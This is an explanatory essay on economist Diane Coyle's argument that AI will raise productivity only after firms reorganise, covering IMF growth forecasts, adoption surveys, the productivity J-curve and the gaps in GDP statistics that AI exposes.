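# Diane Coyle on whether AI will boost productivity and growth

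## Coyle's position and the economic terms it uses

Diane Coyle, Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, is an economist who studies productivity and the statistics governments use to track it. She has become more critical of gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, since publishing *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* in 2014. In *The Measure of Progress* (2025), she argues that the GDP framework, which dates from the 1940s, fits badly with an economy of data, digital services and supply chains that cross several borders. In an interview with Scott Wallsten, the Technology Policy Institute's *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* (2025), she said that GDP still moves with jobs and incomes, but more loosely than it did ten years earlier.

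Since 2023 Coyle has also written and spoken about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Its makers hope it will speed up economic growth. Coyle thinks it could matter a great deal, but only if firms across the economy adopt it and change how they work, and people want what it makes possible. She also expects official statistics to capture the change late and only in part.

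### Output per hour, and what is left over

GDP is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces for final use in a quarter or a year. In this debate, "growth" usually means growth in GDP after statisticians have removed the effect of price changes. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it does not rise when an economy grows only because people work more hours.

Coyle explains productivity with the example of a building site, where a worker with a mechanical digger shifts far more earth in an hour than a worker with a shovel. She used the example in a 2024 column and again in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview, quoted in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026). There she called productivity the measure most closely related to how living standards rise over time.

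But diggers cost money, and output per hour takes no account of that. Total factor productivity (TFP) does. It is the part of output growth left over after economists subtract growth in labour, capital and other measured inputs. In its simplest form the sum is:

growth in output = (labour's share × growth in labour) + (capital's share × growth in capital) + growth in TFP

Suppose a building firm keeps its hours constant and buys diggers that raise its stock of equipment by 15%. If equipment earns a third of the firm's income, the diggers account for 5 percentage points of output growth. If output rises by 8%, labour productivity rises by 8% and TFP by 3%. Those 3 points are a residual, not a direct measurement, and may come from a better design of digger, a foreman who organises the site well, or a mistake in the data. Similarly, a firm that spends heavily on computers and software to run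 AI can raise its output per hour through that spending alone, but its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra inputs account for.

Economists use the term general-purpose technology for a technology, such as steam, electricity or computing, that firms and households use across the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) give the example of electricity in *AI, household time, and productivity*. Electricity made possible the washing machine, the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, which freed time in the home, mostly for women. As women moved into paid jobs, they helped to raise measured productivity growth in the 1970s and 1980s, several decades after electricity arrived. Much of the gain from such a technology therefore depends on its diffusion, meaning its spread across firms and households and how intensively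 each uses it.

### "AI is not a silver bullet"

Coyle gives her fullest statement on policy in a May 2024 newspaper column. She was responding to the *World Economic Outlook*, the forecast that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had published in April. In one chapter, Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) warned of a "significant and broad-based slowdown" in TFP growth, which accounted for more than half of the fall in economic growth since the 2008 financial crisis. In advanced economies, TFP growth fell from 1.3% a year in the late 1990s to 0.2% after the pandemic.

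Coyle (2024), in *AI is not a silver bullet*, gave three reasons for the slowdown. The first is that populations are ageing, so there are more retirees for each worker, and policy can do little about it. The second is that businesses have invested less than they did before 2008, because they expect lower profits and because one shock has followed another. In her account, weak investment leaves workers with less new machinery and also slows the arrival of better methods, since firms take up new technology by buying equipment, software and databases. The third reason is that too many workers and too much capital are in unproductive firms.

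Economists call this last problem misallocation. Li and colleagues measured it indirectly, by estimating how much extra revenue one more worker or machine would earn at different firms in the same industry. If that amount is higher at one firm than at another, the economy would gain by moving resources to the firm where they earn more. In their sample of 20 economies, growing misallocation reduced TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2019. Without that increase, TFP would have grown one and a half times as fast. Coyle wrote that misallocation accounts for about half of the recent *decline* in TFP growth, which is a different quantity, but the problem is large by either figure.

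Coyle used compound growth to show why a percentage point matters. An income growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 25 years at 2.8% and about 39 years at 1.8%. She rounded the second figure to 40. Over 40 years, an income of 100 grows to roughly 300 at the faster rate and 204 at the slower one.

The arithmetic is right, but the growth rates are not the IMF's. Coyle gave 2.8% as the world's growth rate before the financial crisis, and the same figure appears in the Korea Business Herald, where the column was first published. In the IMF chapter, 2.8% is the forecast for 2030, which Li and colleagues compare with an average of 3.8% for 2000–19. With those rates, the doubling time lengthens from about 19 years to 25, a loss of six or seven years rather than fourteen. These rates are also for total output, and average incomes grow more slowly wherever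 the population is rising.

There is a further wrinkle in where the missing percentage point comes from. Li and colleagues split the forecast into its parts:

| Contribution to world growth, percentage points a year | Average, 2000–19 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capital | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 3.8 | 2.8 |

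Slower TFP growth accounts for only a tenth of a percentage point of the expected fall, partly because the 2000–19 average already includes the poor years after 2008. The rest comes from fewer new workers and weaker investment. The TFP slowdown therefore explains much of the past slowdown in growth but little of the further drop Coyle was warning about. Her remedy still makes sense, because faster TFP growth could make up for a shortage of workers, whatever its cause.

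Coyle readily admitted that her remedy is old-fashioned. New firms with better or cheaper products need room to enter a market and grow, and unproductive firms need to close, however unpleasant that looks. Growing businesses need banks and stock markets that will finance them. Trade should be open enough to give domestic firms a reason to make products good enough to export, and governments should protect intellectual property properly. She complained in particular that the United States and other rich countries had let competition enforcement weaken for a decade or two, leaving a few companies dominant in many markets.

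The IMF's estimates support much of Coyle's position. Li and Noureldin's (2024) summary of the chapter, *World Must Prioritize Productivity Reforms to Revive Medium-Term Growth*, puts the gain from reforms of this kind at about 1.2 percentage points of world growth by 2030, and the gain from AI at no more than 0.8. Adding 0.8 points to the forecast of 2.8% gives 3.6%, still short of 3.8%, which is what Coyle meant when she wrote that AI would not close the gap. She also expected the benefits to vary a lot between countries, as they do in the modelling behind the AI estimate. That modelling starts from the United Kingdom, where AI adds 0.9% to 1.5% a year to productivity, and gives many emerging and developing economies less than half of that. For the world as a whole, the range is 0.1 to 0.8 points.

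The evidence for her diagnosis of misallocation is weaker. Li and colleagues found "no systematic evidence" that changes in policy had caused it to worsen. They base their case for reform on a comparison of countries, in which those with more competition, freer trade and easier finance tend to use their resources better. Coyle named the United States for weak competition enforcement, yet it is the economy where the allocation of resources improved, by enough to add 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the IMF's reform scenario, other countries close 15% of their policy gap with it. Weak enforcement and improved allocation can both be true if American markets became more concentrated but still moved workers and capital around faster than markets elsewhere. Li and colleagues also concede that countries have seldom caught up that much in ten years. The column therefore compares a guess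 about AI with a reform programme that few governments have carried out.

The IMF's view has changed little since. Its outlook for 2026 kept the range of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. In April 2026, the IMF still described medium-term growth prospects as lacklustre.

In the same column, Coyle called technology "ultimately the driver of prosperity", from steam and steel to electrification and sanitation, but she objects to governments that wait for it. Four months later, she applied the argument to Britain in an article for The Times of 22 September 2024. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Will AI solve the UK's growth problem?* (2024), raising productivity growth from 1.5% a year to the pre-crisis 2.5% would transform public sector finances. By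 the same doubling rule, output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47.

### Neither hype nor panic

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Coyle wrote in *The promise and peril of generative AI* that "the hype—and the panic—must subside" before anyone could see what the technology was good for in the long run. She did not dismiss the panic, which was about jobs. The summary above her column on the Project Syndicate site says that tools like ChatGPT could displace millions of workers, but could also bring the productivity growth needed to raise incomes. By December 2025 she was telling technology companies that the public heard mostly about a "jobs apocalypse" and dangerous chatbots, and that they should release more of their data if they wanted people to hear anything else. She was complaining about missing evidence, and she has not said that jobs are safe.

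Coyle also has little patience with the idea that digital technology has simply failed to deliver, although there are real grounds for it. Her November 2023 paper takes the puzzle as its title, *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth?* (Coyle 2023). *Can digital innovation including AI improve productivity growth*, an undated Economics Observatory article by Coyle and a co-author, concedes that a wave of innovation "is not showing up" in British productivity overall. They argue that the gains depend on how firms adapt their processes, and on what else firms and governments invest in alongside the technology. In the December 2025 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, Coyle said that there was "massive hype about AI", but that it would still "restructure business processes quite a lot in the end".

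Coyle can attribute disappointing figures to slow adoption or bad statistics, so a sceptic could fairly ask what would prove her wrong. She does leave some room for real failure, since in the same interview she named ageing populations and very unequal incomes as drags on productivity that better measurement would not remove. Her view can also be tested, because it implies that firms that use AI intensively and reorganise around it should outperform firms that only buy it. If careful studies kept finding no difference, her view would be hard to defend.

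Coyle's emphasis has changed over the years. In 2023 she focused on adoption. She credited past growth to process innovation, a change in how companies produce things rather than a new product, and she wanted all businesses to have access to the new tools so that a few large incumbents could not lock the others out. She was still concerned about competition in the 2024 column. In November 2024, she argued on a Bloomberg podcast that public services should lead the take-up of AI in Britain.

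In 2025 Coyle turned to measurement. In March, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why is it so hard to measure AI's effects on productivity?* (2025) quoted her call for data on whether AI saves people time or imposes a "time tax". In October, in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, Coyle (2025) asked whether the transformation was real or just hype, a question the statistics could not settle. She noted that AI and technology shares had produced about three-quarters of that year's gains in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That month, Coyle (2025) also compared researchers to the Victorians, who learned more about steam power and the railways from Dickens and George Eliot than from official figures.

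By 2026 she was looking beyond the firm. The September article with Codreanu and Turrell is about household production, the unpaid work that someone else could in principle be paid to do, such as cooking or filling in forms. In October, in *The business of business is relationships*, Coyle (2026) argued that a company's ties with its employees, suppliers and customers would remain its lasting advantage once it had adopted AI. In December, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, remarks from a debate, Coyle (2026) focused mainly on demand, arguing that AI alone will not drive growth because economic value comes from meeting human needs. None of this reverses what she said in 2023. Process innovation also appears in the statements on measurement, and the household article applies the same question about saved time to people's homes.

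Coyle has not put a number on what AI will add to growth, and she appears never to have published a growth forecast of her own. The closest thing to a forecast of timing is the title of the November 2024 podcast note from the Bennett School of Public Policy, *Why is AI-driven productivity a decade away in the UK* (2024), though an editor may have chosen the words "a decade away". She made one explicit prediction in her December 2026 remarks, that the creation of value will shift towards human relationships, but she attached no growth rate to it.

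## Why firms must reorganise before AI raises productivity

In Coyle's view, AI raises productivity first in the firms that adopt it and change how they work to make use of it. Productivity rises later in the economy as a whole if other firms follow.

Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that cuts the time staff take to draft a claims decision from an hour to ten minutes. If every draft still waits a week for the same manager's approval, the insurer settles no more claims than before. It gains only if it lets staff approve simple claims themselves, or finds them something useful to do with the spare fifty minutes. A firm may also never adopt such a system, because it costs too much or nobody there can think of a use for it. Even if one insurer becomes more efficient, national productivity rises little if its rivals carry on as they were and keep their workers and capital.

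### Changing how things are made

Coyle takes this idea from economic history. In her 2023 column on generative AI, she traces the most sustained productivity booms of the past 200 years to process innovation. One of her examples is interchangeable parts, which transformed manufacturing in the 19th century. Once factories made each part to a standard size, workers could assemble products without filing the pieces to fit. Early in the 20th century, Henry Ford's assembly line split production into a sequence of small steps. Just-in-time production followed in the 1980s. Under this method, parts arrive shortly before workers need them, so a firm ties up less money in stock. In her November 2023 paper, Coyle adds that this method, which Toyota made famous, also gave workers on the line the authority to control quality.

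Coyle uses the example of electricity to explain why such changes take so long, drawing on a 1990 study by the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one or a few engines drove all the machines through a shaft, and the building had several storeys. Electricity allowed each machine to have its own motor, which suited a low building with the machines laid out in the order of the work. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else would have missed most of the productivity benefits. But factory owners had to put up the new buildings, and someone had to build the power stations and the grid, so the benefits arrived about 50 years after the original inventions.

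Coyle picked these examples knowing how they turned out, which weakens them as evidence. They show that large gains came with new ways of working, but not that every important technology leads to them. She also has not named AI's equivalent of the assembly line. In the 2023 paper she was sure that the new models would disrupt business, but wrote that how and how quickly "remains to be seen".

### Why few firms gained from earlier digital tools

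By 2021 the average American spent about eight hours a day online, more than double the figure for 2011, yet productivity had grown very slowly since the mid-2000s. Coyle doubted that the technology was useless, because so many people had taken it up. She thought it more likely that firms need time to learn how to use it, and that only a small minority in Britain and the United States had done so. Across the rich countries, the top 5% or 10% of firms had pulled steadily further ahead of the average.

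To explain this, she drew on *The New Goliaths* (2022) by James Bessen of Boston University. Bessen argues that complex software favours the largest and most technically able companies, because only they can afford to build it and know how to run it. Much of it is also proprietary, so smaller rivals can't just buy the same system. Coyle expected generative AI to favour such companies too, since it needs so much computing power, so she called for wide access to the tools.

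Access now looks like the smaller problem. Language models have become cheaper and easier to use, but large firms are still well ahead in using them, according to *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Slides the same team presented in September 2026, *More than Just Plug & Play*, put AI use in 2025 at 24.3% among British firms with fewer than ten employees, 27.2% among those with 10 to 49, and 44.4% among those with 250 or more. These figures match the late December 2025 survey in *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). By June 2026, according to the ONS, use had risen to 28% among the smallest firms and 49% among the largest, so the gap was still about 20 percentage points.

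### Which firms adopt AI

If small firms can get the tools, something else must be holding many of them back. Coyle and her co-authors Nghi Nguyen, John Lourenze Poquiz and Rebecca Riley suspected a lack of organisational capital, meaning a firm's management practices, routines, know-how and working relationships. They used the Management and Expectations Survey, in which the ONS asks firms with ten or more employees how they are run. Each firm gets a score between 0 and 1. A high-scoring firm reviews its processes regularly, tracks performance, sets clear targets, trains its staff and promotes on merit.

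The team took firms' scores from 2020 and checked whether the same firms were using AI in 2023. Half of the 7,525 firms that answered the technology questions said AI was not applicable to their business. The main comparison excluded those firms, along with any that were only testing AI or did not know. The remaining 1,292 firms either used AI or thought it applicable but had not tried it. The team controlled for productivity, size, age, industry and region.

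Better-managed firms were more likely to use AI. The estimate is 0.263 (revised to 0.275 in the September slides), which means that a firm with a perfect management score would be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of zero. Real firms differ by less than that. A firm one standard deviation (0.16) above the average score would be about four percentage points more likely to use AI, in a group where roughly a third of firms already did. The whole model explains only about 2% of the variation in adoption, so on this evidence management matters but is far from the main difference between users and non-users.

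Two parts of the score account for most of its link with AI use. Firms that set clear targets were more likely to use AI, and so were firms that tracked more performance indicators, although the second link is statistically weaker. Coyle and colleagues suggest that targets and indicators help departments agree on what an AI system is for and whether it works. They also mention that firms already keen on monitoring their workers may buy AI to do more of it. Among 574 firms with several sites, those that made decisions about new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues tentatively suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for it.

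The study's title comes from comparing AI with other technologies. Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and their link with cloud computing was less than half as strong as their link with AI. The result for specialised software proves little. Among firms that considered it applicable and had either adopted it or never tried it, about 93% had adopted it, which left almost no variation for management scores to predict. Robots are a fairer comparison because only about 40% of the equivalent firms used them, and that result still supports the study's conclusion.

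The authors claim only "some support to a causal interpretation", and they do not treat the finding about headquarters as causal. They measured management three years before AI use, so it is unlikely that AI improved the management. They also matched well-managed firms with similar firms that were less well managed, and got the same result. But they could match only on things the survey records, and other factors, such as an ambitious new chief executive, might lead a firm both to introduce targets and to buy AI.

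A larger gap between the study and Coyle's argument is that the study shows which firms adopted AI, an early step in her argument, but not whether adoption made them more productive. An appendix also compares firms using AI with firms that had only tested it, and finds that management scores made no significant difference. Good management seems to help a firm decide to try AI, but this comparison gives no sign that it helps a trial become part of the firm's normal work, which is where reorganisation ought to matter most.

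### The dip before the gain

Reorganising takes time, which could explain why a useful technology makes productivity look worse at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 article, because a graph of productivity dips before it climbs. Coyle has used the idea since 2023.

Imagine a firm whose staff work 100,000 hours a year and produce 10 units an hour. It buys an AI system, then spends part of the next two years training people, tidying its data and redesigning jobs.

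| Year | Hours spent reorganising | Units per hour of ordinary work | Total output | Units per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 900,000 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10.8 | 1,026,000 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.0 | 1,200,000 | 12.0 |

Labour productivity falls by 10% in the first year and ends up 20% above its starting level. At the end of the second year the firm is still 74,000 units behind where it would have been without AI, and it breaks even between four and five months into the third. A manager who gave up after the first year would have taken most of the loss without any of the gain.

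Part of the dip is a measurement error. The 15,000 hours produced a better-organised firm, which has lasting value, but statisticians count the hours as an input and do not count the better organisation as output. Later, they overstate productivity growth because the firm is using an asset that nobody recorded.

The J-curve is a reasonable account of what happened with earlier technologies, but it is easy to misuse, because in year 1 a firm on its way to a 20% gain looks the same as one that has wasted its money.

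### Knowledge that a firm cannot sell

Coyle's October 2026 paper is about the kind of asset that the imaginary firm built in those 15,000 hours. She divides firms' intangible (non-physical) assets into two categories. Knowledge capital is codified, meaning written down or built into software, so the firm can sell it. Organisational intangibles lie in a firm's relationships with its employees, suppliers and customers. They involve tacit knowledge, which people have but can't write down, and are hard to copy or sell.

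Coyle had tried out a version of the scheme in January, in her slides *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles* (Coyle, 2026). She counted standard software, data, brands and purchased research as knowledge capital, and custom software, management ability and supply chains as organisational capital. She said her "lightbulb moment" came when a senior executive at Dell, the computer maker, described the company's supply chain as its key intangible asset.

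Coyle expects organisational intangibles to keep their value because rivals cannot buy them. Any computer maker can pay for the same AI model as Dell, and perhaps for similar software and data, but it cannot buy twenty years of dealings with Dell's suppliers. As AI makes codified knowledge cheaper, a firm's lasting advantage should come from what remains hard to imitate. Her December prediction about human relationships applies the same argument to the whole economy.

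But AI may be able to codify tacit knowledge too, as Coyle had argued that February. *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs* (Coyle, 2026) described a London Underground engineer who had worked out that Victoria line trains needed extra grease on their wheels because the track is unusually curved. When the engineer retired, this knowledge was lost and the trains began to break down more often. An AI system that recorded what such workers repeatedly do might have preserved it. Some economists expect codifying tacit knowledge to give head offices more power over their branches. Others expect the opposite, because machine-learning systems also pick up patterns that nobody can put into words.

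The October argument therefore holds better for relationships than for tacit knowledge in general. A rule about grease is easy to write down once someone has noticed it. But a supplier's willingness to put one customer first in a shortage depends on how that customer has behaved over the years, and writing down that history would not transfer the goodwill to anyone else.

The argument is also in tension with the last link in Coyle's chain. The economy gains most when other firms can copy what the leading firms do, but that copying erodes the leaders' advantage. If the valuable part of using AI is hard to imitate, the leading firms may do well for years while average productivity hardly rises, as happened with the digital tools Bessen wrote about.

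### What firms reported in 2026

Surveys from 2026 fit the first half of the chain well. In June, about 35% of British firms with ten or more employees told the ONS they used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. But the average number of AI technologies used by firms with AI had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of them described their use as extensive. Most were trying to improve what they already did rather than launch new products or enter new markets. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey of mostly small and medium-sized firms, 86% of the smaller firms using AI said job roles had not changed, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).

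Reported gains have been small. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. This is higher than the ONS's figure, partly because the researchers asked about any use across the firm. But 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%.

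By November 2026, firms in the Bank of England's regular survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, according to a Bank report cited in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026). These estimates are managers' impressions of their own firms, and few managers can separate the effect of AI from other changes in those years.

Coyle would expect all of this if firms had bought AI but not yet reorganised. The same results would also be expected if AI did little for most firms. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to compare firms that reorganised with firms that did not.

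The best evidence of that kind predates generative AI. Coyle's 2023 paper cites a study of American manufacturers, which found that those using large datasets to make predictions had significantly higher sales and productivity, but only if they had also invested in equipment, skills and workplace organisation. The evidence on current tools is mostly suggestive. *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a Productivity Institute review commissioned by a technology company, reports that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, but that only one organisation in four had changed how it worked to make the most of AI. Only 6% of firms got 5% or more of their profits from AI. Coyle's case would be much stronger if those firms were among the quarter that had reorganised, but the published summary does not connect the two figures.

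MIT Sloan describes two organisations that encouraged staff to experiment with AI. In one, more than 80% of those involved eventually dropped out, leaving three AI tools in use across the organisation. The other, whose leaders had set up structures to support experiments and cooperation, had 141. This is the kind of contrast Coyle predicts, but it comes from only two organisations, and the number of tools does not measure output.

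Direct comparisons of users with non-users give mixed results. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, plotted the productivity of both groups in 2023 and found them almost identical. The UK government's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)* cites an ONS analysis in which firms using advanced digital technologies, such as AI and cloud computing, had about 19% higher turnover per worker after allowing for management practices. Cloud computing may explain more of that difference than AI does, since in Coyle and colleagues' data 93% of firms that used AI also used cloud computing, while only 11% of cloud users had AI.

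### Whether AI agents change the argument

In all of Coyle's historical examples, machines raised productivity only after people rearranged a factory around them. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, might not need people to reorganise the firm first. An agent could learn to use a firm's old software as it stands, write code to connect two databases, or draft new procedures and train staff in them. If so, the reorganisation would cost less, and agents would do some of it.

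Coyle has conceded part of this. She and Richard Jones wrote in their Economics Observatory article that chatbots might make AI models easier to use. Her 2023 paper cites Bessen's earlier work on the cotton industry, where new machinery at first needed scarce skills and then spread faster as it became standardised. In her February 2026 column, she added that agents could ease negotiations between firms and monitor complex supply chains. She and her co-authors leave open whether better interfaces will lower the organisational barriers or more sophisticated uses will raise them. Their data cannot settle this because they cover firms in 2023, when most businesses were just getting to know chatbots.

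A few of the newer figures support the objection. In the June 2026 survey, 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers to adopting AI. Among firms already using it, 17% of the smallest used it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. Small firms have fewer departments and layers of approval to rearrange, so we would expect this gap if organisation were the obstacle and agents could get round it more easily in simpler firms. But large firms were much more likely to say they did not know how extensively they used AI, so the true gap may be narrower. A start-up built around agents from the first day has no old routines to change, and it could also raise productivity by taking customers from firms that do.

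The best evidence comes from software development, where AI tools arrived early and programmers were well placed to use them. The Productivity Institute reports that AI tools have more than tripled the code developers write but raised the software they release by only 30%, because people must still review and test the code before release. More capable agents can take over some of this checking, but someone has to decide how much they may do unsupervised and who is responsible when a release goes wrong. An agent can draft a plan that moves decisions from one manager to another, but only someone with authority over both managers can implement it.

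Agents seem more likely to shorten the dip in the J-curve than to eliminate it. If they halved the hours that the imaginary firm spends reorganising in each of the two years, output per hour would fall by 5% instead of 10% in the first year, and the firm would break even shortly before the end of the second. That would shorten Coyle's timeline, but firms would still have to reorganise before their productivity rose.

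AI might also raise productivity without most firms having to reorganise. Jona-Lasinio (2026), in *Discussion of "Is Generative AI coming for intangibles?"*, a response to Coyle's slides at a conference in Rome, described AI as an innovation in the method of innovation, a technology that makes research more productive. If AI helps researchers develop a better drug, for example, a hospital can prescribe it without redesigning its management. Coyle and Jones had already partly answered this point in their article, noting that AI can suggest candidate molecules very quickly, but drug companies may be short of good ways to screen them and to predict how they will act on a disease. If so, faster suggestions will mostly lengthen the queue for testing.

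## What GDP and productivity statistics miss about AI

When AI makes a firm or household more efficient, official statistics may show the gain late or not at all. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) examined the national accounts, the tables from which statisticians calculate GDP, to find where this could happen. Statisticians omit some output altogether and record other output without being able to tell that AI contributed to it. Only the omissions can make growth look slower than it is.

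### Output that nobody counts

Free chatbots are the simplest example of something valuable that household consumption statistics leave out. Statisticians value what households buy at the price they pay, so a ChatGPT subscription adds to consumer spending and a free account adds nothing. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. They put the paying share at around 3%, although their figures give nearly 4%.

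Economists have suggested several ways to fill this gap. Statisticians could count what the free service costs to run, or value it at the price of the paid version. They could also ask people how much money they would want to give it up. Erik Brynjolfsson and others favour adding consumers' benefits from free digital goods to GDP, in a measure called GDP-B. Coyle told the Technology Policy Institute that this measure needs to account for people's limited time. Someone might put a high value on each of twenty apps, but nobody has time to enjoy all twenty.

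Paid services raise a different problem. To find out how much real output has grown, statisticians adjust spending with a deflator, the price index used to turn spending in money into a measure of real output. Roughly:

growth in real output = growth in spending − growth in the deflator

Suppose a customer pays £20 a month for a chatbot for two years, and in the second year it can do twice as much work. The monthly price has not changed, so real output looks flat. If statisticians measured the price per unit of work instead of per month, they would find that the price had halved and real output had doubled. They make this kind of adjustment for goods such as cars, whose features are easy to list and fairly stable. AI services change faster, and their features are harder to define.

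The price index used to adjust spending for inflation can greatly change measured output, as Coyle found in telecoms. Engineers told the ONS that its price index for their industry was nonsense, because it had been flat for ten years while the data flowing over the networks had grown enormously. When Coyle and others looked for a better index, their methods gave price falls of between 40% and 90%. For the same spending, a 40% fall means two-thirds more real output, and a 90% fall means ten times as much. The size of the fall depends on whether services are weighted by revenue or every byte counts equally, and neither method is obviously right. Coyle says the correction added 0.2 percentage points a year to British GDP growth. Statisticians will have to make similar judgements about AI, since a longer answer from a chatbot is not necessarily a better one.

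Public services are even harder to measure because most have no price. Statisticians often value their output at what it costs to provide. A council office might spend £400,000 a year processing 8,000 applications for housing help. If AI lets the same staff process 10,000, the office's recorded output does not change. If the office instead processes the same 8,000 for £320,000, its recorded output falls by a fifth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves government out of its productivity series for this reason, as Syverson (2016) explains in a footnote to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. Coyle and Poquiz would rather measure outcomes, such as whether patients recover.

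### Output recorded without its cause

When a bank buys an AI service, statisticians treat it as an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in producing something else. They subtract its cost from the value of the bank's output to avoid counting it twice. If the AI helps the bank produce more, the extra output should already be in GDP. But surveys group AI with other software, so nobody can trace the extra output to it. Adoption surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends or on what. Much AI also reaches firms inside products they already had, such as Microsoft 365.

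The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP, makes AI a separate category of software. Carol Corrado, an economist known for her work on intangible investment, thinks this is already "next to useless" because companies have built language models into search engines and office software (Corrado 2025, *Review of "Making AI Count"*). She also points out that American industry accounts still group software producers with publishers of newspapers, magazines and books.

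Better data on purchases would not show how firms had changed their methods either. Coyle and Poquiz imagine a statistician drawing up tables of what each industry bought and sold during the Industrial Revolution. The tables would have shown more steam engines bought and more cotton sold, but not the rise of the factory. To see that, the statistician would have had to count factories and urban textile workers.

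The same difficulty affects TFP. Qantas has used AI to plan flight routes that burn less fuel, and Walmart uses it to forecast demand so that its shops run out of stock less often. Savings like these raise TFP, but TFP is a residual, so a rise in it does not show whether AI was responsible.

Corrado thinks Coyle and Poquiz are too dismissive. She argues that TFP will capture the costs that AI saves, as it did with earlier technologies, and that policymakers need to know how large the effect is as well as how it came about. She and three co-authors used existing accounts to track the production and use of software and software research. These contributed about half of the growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Corrado reads this as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect, but the figure covers all software, and most of those years came before ChatGPT.

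The disagreement over TFP is mostly about priorities, since TFP can show how much efficiency has improved without showing why. Corrado's point is limited, though, because TFP captures a saving only if statisticians record the output that goes with it, and AI may sometimes help people by making that output unnecessary.

### How a better service can lower GDP

Technical progress normally means more output from the same inputs. In a 2017 paper, Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura described another kind, output-saving technical change, which serves people as well as before, or better, while measured output falls. For example, if a chatbot correctly tells someone that a rash will clear up by itself, the clinic records one fewer appointment and the patient saves a morning.

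Output can also disappear from GDP when people start doing the work themselves at home. The production boundary is the line in the national accounts between activity counted in GDP and activity left out, such as most unpaid household services. For example, GDP includes the work of cooking a restaurant meal but not the work of cooking dinner at home. Digital tools have already moved a lot of work out of GDP by letting customers take over tasks from bank clerks, travel agents and supermarket cashiers.

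*Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) gives the example of probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. A high-street lawyer in Britain might charge £12,000 for it, while AI models can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free. To see how this affects the statistics, imagine an economy with 10,000 hours of paid work. A law firm spends 100 of those hours on one estate and earns £12,000. Each of the other 9,900 hours produces £40 of output. With a chatbot's help, the family can settle the estate in 30 hours of its own time.

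| What happens | GDP | Paid hours | Output per paid hour | Family's unpaid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer handles probate | £408,000 | 10,000 | £40.80 | 0 |
| The family uses a chatbot and keeps the £12,000 | £396,000 | 9,900 | £40.00 | 30 |
| The family spends the £12,000 on something that takes 100 hours to produce | £408,000 | 10,000 | £40.80 | 30 |
| The family spends the £12,000 on something that takes 300 hours to produce | £408,000 | 10,200 | £40.00 | 30 |

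If the family keeps the money, GDP falls by 2.9%. One estate would not noticeably change GDP in a real economy, but thousands might. Output per hour falls by 2%, because the lawyer's work brought in £120 an hour and nothing has replaced it. The family saves £12,000 in return for 30 hours of paperwork, but the law firm loses £12,000, so most of the family's gain comes at the firm's expense. The country as a whole gains 70 hours, the lawyer's 100 less the family's 30, and these are worth little until somebody uses them.

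Suppose the family then spends the money on a new kitchen. GDP returns to its original £408,000, so measured growth is zero, although the economy has now produced a kitchen as well as the settled estate. If fitting a kitchen takes more hours per pound than legal work does, as in the last row, measured productivity stays 2% lower even though nobody has become worse at their job.

The example slightly overstates AI's benefits. Some families would have done the paperwork themselves anyway, and a chatbot does not take responsibility for its mistakes as a lawyer does. However, some families could not have afforded £12,000. If a chatbot helps them, GDP does not fall, but their gain is still missing from the statistics.

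### What people use AI for at home

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI use outside work. It is based on about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Coyle advised the project and wrote a guest comment for the report. Mihai Codreanu, her co-author on the September article about households, is one of the report's Google authors.

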